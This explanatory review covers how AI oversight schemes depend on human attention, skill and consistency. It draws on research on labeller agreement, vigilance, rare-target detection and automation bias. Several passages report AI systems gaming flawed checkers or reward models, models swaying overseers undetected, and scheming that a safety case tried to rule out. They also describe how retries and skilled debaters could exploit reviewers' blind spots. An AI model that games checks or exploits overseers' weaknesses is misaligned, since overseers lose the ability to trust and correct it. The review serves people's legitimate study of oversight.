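# What AI oversight schemes assume about human attention, skill and consistency

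## Where people stand in AI oversight, and how their errors spread

AI oversight is the use of human judgment to train, test or restrain artificial intelligence systems. Nobody has written a complete specification of good behaviour for a chatbot or a coding assistant, so developers ask people whether an answer is good, whether a program contains a fault, or whether an action may go ahead. An oversight scheme is a procedure that uses these judgments, and an overseer is a person who makes them. Overseers range from hourly contractors who label answers to security specialists and senior engineers.

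The most widely used scheme is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An overseer reads two AI answers to the same request and marks the better one, a choice recorded as a preference label. Developers collect thousands of these labels and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. They then train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Overseers work at the start of this process and never see most of the behaviour that their labels shape.

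Other schemes place the person closer to the finished system. In red teaming, the overseer acts as an attacker and tries to make the system misbehave, to find its faults before release. In assisted review, an expert judges work such as a long program with help from an AI critic that points out possible mistakes. Many current models also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning text, before they answer or act, and an overseer can read it for signs of trouble. Agents are AI systems that take actions such as running commands, sending email or spending money, and the overseer often approves or refuses each risky step.

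Other schemes are meant for work that is too hard for a person to judge directly. Decomposition splits a hard question into small ones, has people answer those and combines the answers. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one assigned answer. Researchers call the general aim scalable oversight, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes it as turning harder problems into easier ones that people can judge reliably. Developers can also have other AI systems do most of the checking and keep people at the final step, where they audit a sample.

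### Four demands on the overseer

All of these schemes need some mix of attention, skill, consistency and throughput from people. People run short of each for different reasons, and fixing one shortage may not help with another.

Attention means noticing what is there throughout a shift. An engineer who approves an agent's commands may know what a dangerous one looks like and still approve it after an afternoon of harmless requests. Skill is the ability to tell good work from bad given full attention and plenty of time. Someone without the relevant mathematics will not find the gap in a proof, however long they look. Consistency means giving the same verdict on the same material regardless of the wording, the order or the time of day. Where a scheme pools several people's verdicts, it also means that they apply a similar standard. Throughput is how much material an overseer can judge in a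 given time.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the consistency of 50 people doing an ordinary preference-labelling task. After some choices, participants had to explain their preference on a page that showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and some wrote fluent reasons for liking the answer they had just turned down. The result suggests that many of the preferences were weakly held, and that a different page layout might have produced different ones. It does not show that the original labels were wrong, since real labelling pipelines do not swap answers.

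Two numbers describe how well an overseer finds faults. The hit rate is the share of real problems the overseer catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases the overseer flags. Neither is informative enough alone, because an overseer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate but doesn't separate real problems from harmless cases.

Much writing on scalable oversight concentrates on skill, and imagines an AI system so advanced that no human could follow what it does. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks this misses the more central case. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, he describes people who could understand any one action if they spent long enough on it, but who face far too many actions to do so. Developers must then set an oversight budget per action, which determines how subtle a fault can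 be before reviewers miss it. He expects this case to matter because the first dangerous systems may not be much smarter than people. He finds it quite plausible that a reviewer with a few minutes to spare would fail to understand one of their actions, but implausible that people would still fail if they spent an entire project's budget on it. He grants that the distinction between lacking skill and lacking time disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions.

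Shlegeris also separates throughput from latency, the delay before a verdict arrives. A team may produce enough verdicts in total but deliver them too late. Agents sit idle while they wait for approval, which gives their owners a reason to stop requiring it, and training on a model's recent behaviour works worse when the labels arrive late. More reviewers or faster tools can ease both problems, but they don't help an overseer who cannot judge the action at all.

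### The unstated premise

Descriptions of oversight schemes usually cover the AI in detail and the person only briefly. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), observe that human judgments enter at every stage, from selecting training data to supervising deployed systems, but that the cognitive and social properties of these judgments remain "strikingly under-examined". They name five bottlenecks: judgment is biased and shifts with context, values differ between people and are disputed, attention and throughput are limited, counterfactual reasoning is weak, and overseers have trouble verifying work beyond their own expertise.

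Most of that list restates the four demands. Context-sensitive judgment is a failure of consistency, and verification limited by expertise is a shortage of skill. Counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have happened if the system had acted otherwise, is a skill few people have practiced much. Contested values are different, because two attentive and expert overseers can disagree simply because they want different things, and performing better would not resolve their disagreement.

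The theory of scalable oversight has the same gap. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) found that the founding proposals for debate and decomposition assume a single person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. In research, some of the small questions remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model is to the safety of a different model. The simplification is defensible in a first theory, and Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful wherever the parts are easier to judge than the whole. They leave open whether the parts are easier to judge for the questions that matter most.

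Google DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on this assumption. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. Google DeepMind wrote this one to show that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which here means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. One step in the argument is that a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. This step is based on the premise that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, and that AI systems inside the company would face comparable oversight.

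Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months on the document and called its reliance on human oversight unjustified. They gave five grounds:

- The safety case describes the oversight only in the abstract, with no account of who reviews what, who can refuse, or how fast anyone can step in.
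- Ordinary oversight has failed before. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines.
- AI systems differ from employees. They act faster, many copies share the same weights and so may fail together, and they can produce more output than people can realistically review.
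- Commercial pressure favours lighter checks, and reviewers relax as their trust in a system grows.
- People have predictable weaknesses, among them alert fatigue, time pressure and automation bias (a readiness to accept what a machine proposes). In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56% of the time without detection.

The accidents at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike show that one bad change can pass through normal controls, but they are weaker evidence of how often a deliberate saboteur would succeed. Barrett and colleagues set out to show only that the safety case had not established that oversight at Google would work, not that it would fail. DeepMind had listed several of the weaknesses, and the reviewers could not tell whether the document had informed a deployment decision or was a research exercise. Even so, the claim about stealth rested on the premise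 about human oversight. DeepMind labelled its support for that premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither, only an intuitive analogy with human employees.

### Random and systematic error

The pattern of an overseer's mistakes matters at least as much as their number. Random errors cancel out over many judgments, but systematic errors don't, because they all go in the same direction.

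Random errors in preference labels increase the number of labels needed for training. Suppose one of two answers is better, and the overseer marks the wrong one with probability *e*, independently each time. If a correct label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the average label is (1 − *e*) − *e*, or 1 − 2*e*, which is the signal left for training. Averaging over *n* labels shrinks the random scatter in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a signal half as strong needs four times as many labels to stand out equally clearly. In general, the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2*e*)².

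| Labels flipped (*e*) | Signal left (1 − 2*e*) | Labels needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a result of this form for direct preference optimization, a method that trains on preference labels without a separate reward model. The gap between the trained system and the best possible one is at most proportional to 1/(1 − 2*e*) × √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of adjustable parameters. Holding this bound fixed and solving for *n* gives the square in the table. The proof assumes that the flip rate is known and that flips don't depend on the content of the answers.

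Error rates in ordinary labelling fall well within the table's range. If two people make purely random errors at the same rate and agree on 63% of pairs, a figure Wu cites for one widely used dataset, each is wrong about a quarter of the time. Because of the square, one label with a 10% chance of error carries as much signal as 16 labels with a 40% chance, which is relevant to Shlegeris's interest in buying fewer and better labels.

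When an overseer's two kinds of mistake differ in frequency, the signal is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, known as Youden's index. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out the consequences for a model trained on right-or-wrong verdicts. If the hit rate is higher, wrong answers die out and the noise mainly slows training. If the two rates are equal, the model drifts, and if the false alarm rate is higher, training makes the model steadily worse. They found the same boundary when they trained a small model to write Python code and deliberately corrupted the verdicts.

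Experiments mostly confirm that training tolerates random error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of training in which a program or another model, rather than a person, marks the answers. In one study, a model that initially scored under 5% on a mathematics test reached 72% after training with the verdicts reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when none were reversed. A different model collapsed with 30% reversed, where the formula predicts only slower learning. For the kind of labels that people give, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model scored 0.80 on a standard test when a quarter of its training labels were arbitrary and 0.76 when half were. This is a milder test than flipping half of the labels, because an arbitrary label is sometimes right by chance.

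Wu flipped labels and measured the gap between a reward model's scores for the better and the worse answer. The gap halved when 16% of labels were wrong for one model and when 33% were wrong for another. The 25% in the table falls between these figures. Flipping labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping them on the easiest 30% left it largely intact. Tired or unsure people presumably make most of their mistakes on the hard pairs.

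When errors are systematic, more data only makes the wrong conclusion firmer. Suppose each vote has a 60% chance of going to a fluent but false answer over a true but awkward one. The true answer would still win a majority of ten votes about one time in six, but it would practically never win a majority of ten thousand. Psychologists have documented many such biases. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, mentions anchoring on an initial number and changes in preference caused by an irrelevant third option. Researchers have seldom studied how these effects carry over to judging open-ended text.

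Two theoretical papers derive limits on learning from human feedback. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats human feedback as a channel of limited capacity and derives a minimum error that more labels cannot reduce while that capacity stays fixed. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, reaches a similar minimum by several routes. Its central theorem is less surprising than it looks, since it already assumes that the best fit to human judgments differs from the best answer. The paper's more useful point is that a signal with information that people's judgments lack, such as the result of running a program, can reduce or remove the minimum error. A second AI model trained on the same human judgments can smooth out random noise but may keep their systematic bias.

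Systematic error is also hard to detect from people's answers themselves. Asking people the same question twice shows how inconsistent they are but doesn't reveal a bias they all share. *CleanRM* (2026) makes the related point that error rates generally can't be recovered from noisy feedback alone, so its method depends on a small set of labels known to be correct. Such a set may not exist for questions beyond anyone's expertise.

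### Second reviewers and repeated attempts

The usual remedy for an unreliable reviewer is to add another. If two reviewers each catch half of the faults and their misses are independent, together they miss a quarter (½ × ½). Five such reviewers miss about 3%. But if they all miss the same faults, even five reviewers still miss half. Real pairs fall somewhere between, depending on how similar their training, tools and habits are.

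AI reviewers also tend to make the same errors as one another. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same concern about combining many pieces of evidence into an overall judgment of safety. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe are much weaker evidence than they appear if all ten rest on the same assumption, which may be false. Human reviewers share biases and AI systems doing research may share weights, so we can't multiply the probabilities as if their errors were independent.

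Repeated attempts work against the reviewer in a similar way. If a reviewer catches 90% of faults and 20 flawed attempts come up for review, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An agent can therefore get a flawed attempt through by retrying, without any intention to deceive. A second look at the attempt that passed would probably catch the fault if the reviewer's lapse was random, but the same reviewer would miss it again if it lies in a blind spot.

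Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this pattern with automatic software tests as the reviewer. Generating new solutions until one passes cannot lower the chance that a wrong solution passes, and that chance limits the accuracy a weak model can reach on any budget. The limit depends heavily on how good the model is at the task, so the same reviewer's approval is much less reliable on hard tasks than on easy ones. Suppose a reviewer passes all sound work and 10% of flawed work. If half of a model's attempts are sound, 9% of the approved work is flawed. That share rises to 47% if one attempt in ten is sound, and to 91% if one in a hundred is.

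Training also selects for approval, on a far larger scale. In a controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a faulty checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model trained against it ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. Wu tested a reward model trained on labels, half of which had been flipped. The answer it scored highest, out of as many as 64, was no better than a random pick, yet the top score kept rising as the number of answers grew. A developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. Bowkis and colleagues expect that in research done by AI trained on human approval, the surviving mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

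Models do not learn to exploit every gap in the checks they are trained against. In the "python" experiments, a trigger that worked only half the time did not become common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that when three families of models were trained against ordinary software tests that were too lenient, the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any of them. The tests still separated right from wrong on average, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. How often a model finds a gap and how much it gains from it seem to affect whether training reinforces the habit.

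### When a scheme degrades gracefully

An oversight scheme degrades gracefully if it loses safety roughly in proportion to the overseer's errors, without collapsing suddenly. The clearest case is moderate random error in labels. Raising the share of wrong labels from 10% to 25% multiplies the number of labels needed by about two and a half, which a developer can pay for. Degradation is no longer graceful at higher error rates, where going from 40% to 45% multiplies the number needed by four. A panel of reviewers degrades gracefully to the extent that its members miss different things.

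A gatekeeper can also meet the definition. If an agent's bad actions are accidents, unrelated to what the gatekeeper tends to overlook, then a gatekeeper who misses twice as many lets through about twice as much harm. This stops being true when an agent retries until something passes, or when a training process rewards approval, because both search for what the gatekeeper misses. Proportional harm is also still too much when a single miss is irreversible. To keep the chance that any of 20 flawed attempts passes at about 2%, the gatekeeper needs a 99.9% chance of catching each one.

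A low error rate in a test of overseers does not show which situation a scheme is in. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from AISI, makes this point about debate. Judges might be wrong on only 1% of the questions that people normally meet, but skilled debaters choose which questions reach the judge and could draw most of them from that 1%. Developers can see which questions trained debaters put to people and could test judges on those, but many of those questions have no trusted answer to check the judges against.

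## How well people check things in other fields

People's accuracy is easier to measure in older checking jobs than in AI oversight, because the experimenter knows whether a radar screen showed a submarine or an X-rayed bag held a gun. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how well people do tasks like these.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols watched radar screens for the faint marks that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to care, but they missed more marks as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

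Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the laboratory version Mackworth built, the Clock Test. A pointer moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. Some people watched for two hours, others for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between. Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The break restored performance completely. Psychologists call the decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

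Signal detection theory separates two reasons people can miss more signals. Their sensitivity may have fallen, so they are worse at telling signals from non-signals, or their criterion may have become stricter, so they want more evidence before reporting a signal. A stricter criterion lowers both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, but an overseer whose criterion has drifted can still tell good work from bad. New instructions might raise the hit rate again, along with the false alarm rate, but they wouldn't restore lost sensitivity.

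People detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch, and researchers have argued for decades about whether they become less able to tell signals from noise (lower sensitivity) or less willing to report them (a stricter criterion). *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute. Most studies from the 1960s and 1970s found a stricter criterion and little or no loss of sensitivity. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions then found a fairly large average loss of sensitivity. Recent work has challenged that result, partly because false alarms are so rare in many of these experiments that sensitivity is hard to estimate. A third possibility is that people stop looking for a while. Someone who daydreams for a minute produces no hits and no false alarms, which looks in the data like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. *Understanding vigilance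 and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that lapses and a stricter criterion were the consistent causes of the decline in the latest studies that measured lapses separately.

The decrement tends to be steeper when events arrive quickly. In several experiments with complex displays of 6 to 36 signal sources, it was small or absent over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. Reviewing a difficult program is probably more like monitoring those displays than watching a clock hand, which is closer to approving a long run of routine commands.

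### Rare faults

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to find target objects in cluttered images somewhat like baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This tendency to miss targets more often when they are rarer is called the prevalence effect.

The low-prevalence effect is mostly a change in how willing people are to report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size, which may be overstated because smaller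 studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff argued that many of these misses happened because people pressed the wrong key. Their 20 participants searched for tools among other objects. Those who could not change an answer missed 10% of the targets when one in two displays had a target, 19% when one in ten did and 31% when one in fifty did. Those who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed 4%, 10% and 10% at the same three rates. Many had evidently pressed "absent" out of habit and seen the target just afterwards.

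*Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) replied to earlier work with a harder search of baggage images, in which people still missed targets more often when they were rare, even with the chance to correct their answers. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people and traced most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Being able to correct an answer helps with slips, but not when someone never noticed the target.

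Professionals miss rare targets too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, according to a summary of the study, *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. The two settings probably differed in more than how often cancer appeared, since people may also take more care when reading a test set.

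Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which newly trained airport screeners showed the same pattern. Banned objects were rare in every set of images except the fourth. The screeners were better at finding them in that set, and the improvement carried over when the objects became rare again.

Most laboratory studies use targets that appear in 2 to 5% of images. Below that range, detection seems to fall much further. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes Mitroff and Biggs's analysis of millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players had nothing at stake, so these figures are a poor estimate for professional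 screeners, but they are a reason to doubt that a hit rate measured with common faults will hold for very rare ones.

### Checking a colleague's work

Engineers who calculate the risk of a nuclear accident need a figure for the chance that one worker overlooks another's mistake. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out a method for estimating such figures, and their final edition of 1983 assigned these values:

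| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with written materials | 10% |
| Routine check without written materials | 20% |
| Special one-off check, with something to alert the checker | 5% |
| Check that involves active participation, such as taking a measurement | 1% |
| Second checker on a routine task | 50% |

Swain and Guttmann relied heavily on expert judgment and gave each value an uncertainty factor of five, so the 10% could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 50%. The order of the estimates is more informative than the exact numbers. In these estimates, a person who has to measure something does far better than one who only looks it over.

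The 50% for a second checker reflects dependence between the two people, since the second knows that someone has already checked. Under the handbook's formulas, if the second checker would miss an error with probability *N* when working alone, and the first checker has missed it, the second will miss it with probability (1 + 6*N*)/7 under moderate dependence and (1 + *N*)/2 under high dependence. With *N* at 10%, these come to 23% and 55%. If the first checker also misses 10% of errors, both would miss 1% of errors if they were independent and 5.5% if they were highly dependent.

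Experiments on pairs suggest that the benefit of a second person depends on how the two work together. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees, who watched a light move around a ring of lamps and pressed a button when a lamp failed to light. Pairs who could talk about the signals kept a high combined score for 90 minutes, while people working alone declined after the first half-hour. Sharing a booth without discussing the signals made no significant difference to individual scores. In two of the experiments, these booth partners' scores correlated at 0.71 and 0.77, so partners tended to do well or badly together.

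Adding a second person hasn't reliably solved the problem of missed rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments by Wolfe's group in which having two people search together did not raise detection. In breast screening, though, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with test cases planted among the real ones was no more sensitive than screening with a second reader.

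### Reading speed in software inspection

In a software inspection, people read code line by line to find defects before anyone runs it. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs by developers who had recorded their own review times and defects. Developers found a larger share of the defects when they read more slowly, even after allowing for differences in their ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, they found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs. They were reviewing their own small programs, which they already understood.

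*Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (Cohen, 2006) covers a larger set of reviews, 2,500 from the company Cisco. Among reviewers who read faster than 450 lines an hour, 87% found fewer defects per line than average. Cohen's company sold software for code review, which is a reason for caution about the result. Also, nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so some of the fast reviews may have been of cleaner code. Kemerer and Paulk's study is stronger evidence that speed itself matters, because of its controls.

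A reviewer who reads 200 lines of code an hour needs 25 hours to read a 5,000-line change, and may still miss close to half of its defects. To approve the change in an afternoon, the reviewer would have to read more than six times as fast.

### Relying on automation

Machines already do part of the checking in aircraft, power stations and hospitals, and the people who supervise them develop two related problems. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on both. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, usually while other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias is the readiness to accept a machine's output. It leads people to overlook problems the machine did not flag (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong advice (errors of commission).

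In the best-known complacency experiment, published by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges. They caught only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

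Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested students in a simulated cockpit with and without an automated aid. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% of the same events for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it 65% of the time, although the gauges in front of them were correct.

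Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that practice does not remove complacency, and that instructions do not remove automation bias. Two-person crews showed automation bias too. Parasuraman and Manzey explained both problems by saying that people move their limited attention to wherever it seems most needed, which is sensible when the machine is nearly always right. Neville Moray, who studied how operators monitor machines, objected to the word "complacency" for this reason. Someone who checks a reliable system at the ideal rate will still miss an occasional failure, so a miss alone doesn't prove that the person monitored too little.

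Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) apply this literature to AI in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They note that overseers can overlook inaccurate outputs, fail to intervene effectively and introduce errors of their own. They also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Their paper offers a framework but no new measurements, and they consider the conditions for effective oversight still poorly understood.

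### Rest, pay, feedback and training

Rest has the clearest benefit. In Bergum and Lehr's experiments, trainees who took ten-minute breaks between half-hour sessions kept a high, nearly constant hit rate, whether signals came 6 or 24 times an hour. The hit rate of trainees who worked without breaks declined.

Pay had a much smaller effect. Trainees who earned 20 cents for each signal they caught and lost 20 cents for each miss did better than unpaid trainees for the first 20 minutes, but no better after that. In a later session without pay, they did worse than people who had never been paid. Visits from an officer raised performance throughout, but the officers also pointed out missed signals, so the benefit may have come partly from feedback.

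It is less clear whether encouragement helps. In one of Mackworth's conditions, participants improved sharply after a telephone message urging them to try harder. Klein and Feltmate attribute the improvement to the interruption, and report that urging people to be attentive had no effect.

Feedback can help or hurt depending on how common faults are. It reduced the decline in performance over time in Mackworth's work, although Bergum and Lehr found no significant benefit. In searches for rare targets, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial was associated with people needing stronger evidence before they reported a target. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that no target was there, which presumably teaches people not to expect one. In experiments by Wolfe's group, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection when targets became rare again, but also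 raised false alarms.

Training helps most when the thing to look for stays the same. The National Academies describe an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which several hundred practice trials made a detection task automatic, and performance then held steady for the whole session. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) found that training with examples of the machine failing reduced complacency but did not remove it. General professional experience seems to protect people less, since Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how far their criterion shifted.

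Experts can stay accurate over long sessions in some settings. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* includes a four-month field study of screeners who worked for up to an hour. Their hit rate stayed stable at low and medium workloads, but at high workloads they sped up over time and missed more.

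Radiologists also have more time than most laboratory participants. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists typically spent 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, compared with under three seconds per display in the experiment. They also cite a radiology study that found no significant prevalence effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found none either, even among novices, though its task was fairly easy. But the mammography results show that experts can miss many rare cancers even when they have time to look.

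### When checking works well

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when an expert's quick judgment deserves trust. They began as opponents, because Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment and Klein had studied skilled firefighters and nurses, but they agreed on two requirements. The environment must contain regular cues to the right answer, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues, which normally takes prompt and clear feedback. People also feel confident in fields that meet neither requirement, so an expert's confidence can't substitute for them.

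According to research on checking, faults should be frequent enough for the overseer to keep expecting them, and sessions should be short, with breaks about every half-hour. The criteria should be clear, ideally with something to measure. The display also matters. Bergum and Lehr's trainees caught 95% of signals on a meter whose needle swung visibly, compared with 82% on the ring of lamps.

An employer can shorten sessions, write checklists and improve displays fairly easily, but frequent faults and quick feedback are harder to arrange. As an AI system improves, its overseers see fewer real faults, so they get less practice at recognising them and have less reason to expect one. When the work is beyond the overseers' expertise, there may be nobody who can promptly tell them whether their judgements were right.

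## Preference labels: comparing answers by the thousand

Preference labellers make a decision about every pair of answers, so they avoid one problem of keeping watch, which is waiting half an hour for something to happen. But they seldom get the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought expertise needs. A labeller who picks a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one will probably never learn of the mistake.

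### From a choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later RLHF work. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For each customer request, a contractor worked out what the customer probably wanted and ranked between four and nine answers. OpenAI at first also asked contractors to mark potentially harmful answers, but stopped because they could not see how customers would use the answers and had to guess too much.

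The instructions also determined what counted as better. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled answers for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A preference label therefore reflects the employer's instructions as well as the labeller's own taste.

Ranking produces data quickly, since nine answers make 36 pairs. The rankings for the 33,000 requests that OpenAI used came to between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. They contain far fewer independent judgments, because a contractor who misreads a request may get every pair in that ranking wrong. OpenAI saw a sign of this when it shuffled the pairs together and the reward model overfitted after one pass, memorising the training pairs and doing worse on new ones. Calculations about how errors average out should therefore count rankings, not pairs. To save money, OpenAI had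 only one contractor label most comparisons.

A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. Developers fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))

If two answers have equal scores, each should win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

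The AI system then writes answers to new requests, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used another 31,000 requests for this stage, without any human labels. A penalty keeps the system from moving too far from its starting point. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the known solution to this trade-off between score and penalty in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. The ideal system multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(*r*/*β*), up to a constant factor, where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is the strength of the penalty.

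This formula can turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong one in the system's answers. Suppose labellers choose a flattering answer over a blunt one 60% of the time, and the starting model writes each equally often. The fitted difference in score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With *β* at 0.1, the ideal system writes the flattering answer about 58 times as often as the blunt one. Real training usually stops short of that ratio, but it still makes flattering answers more common. The result is the same if 60% of labellers like flattery and 40% dislike it, because a single score cannot represent their disagreement.

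RLHF assumes that a labeller would make the same choice on another day, has time to check both answers, and can tell a right answer from a plausible but wrong one. Researchers have tested each of these assumptions about consistency, throughput and skill.

### How often labellers agree

In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers comparing pairs of summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, whereas two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. The labellers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The researchers agreed among themselves only 73% of the time, so carelessness among contractors cannot fully explain the disagreement.

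The InstructGPT figures were similar. Contractors who produced the training labels agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that had not taken OpenAI's screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening did not visibly raise agreement.

More recent annotators have not agreed more often. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers tried out 50 candidates and kept 16, all of whom had a university degree and had judged at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. Even after this screening, they agreed only 67.0% of the time on average on ordinary pairs, with a range of 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. The tasks differ too much from OpenAI's for these figures to show a decline over time.

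A rough check using figures from the summary project suggests that much of this disagreement was random. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If labellers and researchers all made independent mistakes on about 17% of pairs, a single labeller would agree with a researcher 72% of the time and a majority of three would agree 78% of the time, which is close to the observed result. The check cannot detect mistakes that labellers and researchers share, because those count as agreement.

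### Asking the same person twice

Different values can explain why two people disagree, but they are a less likely explanation when someone disagrees with their own earlier choice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

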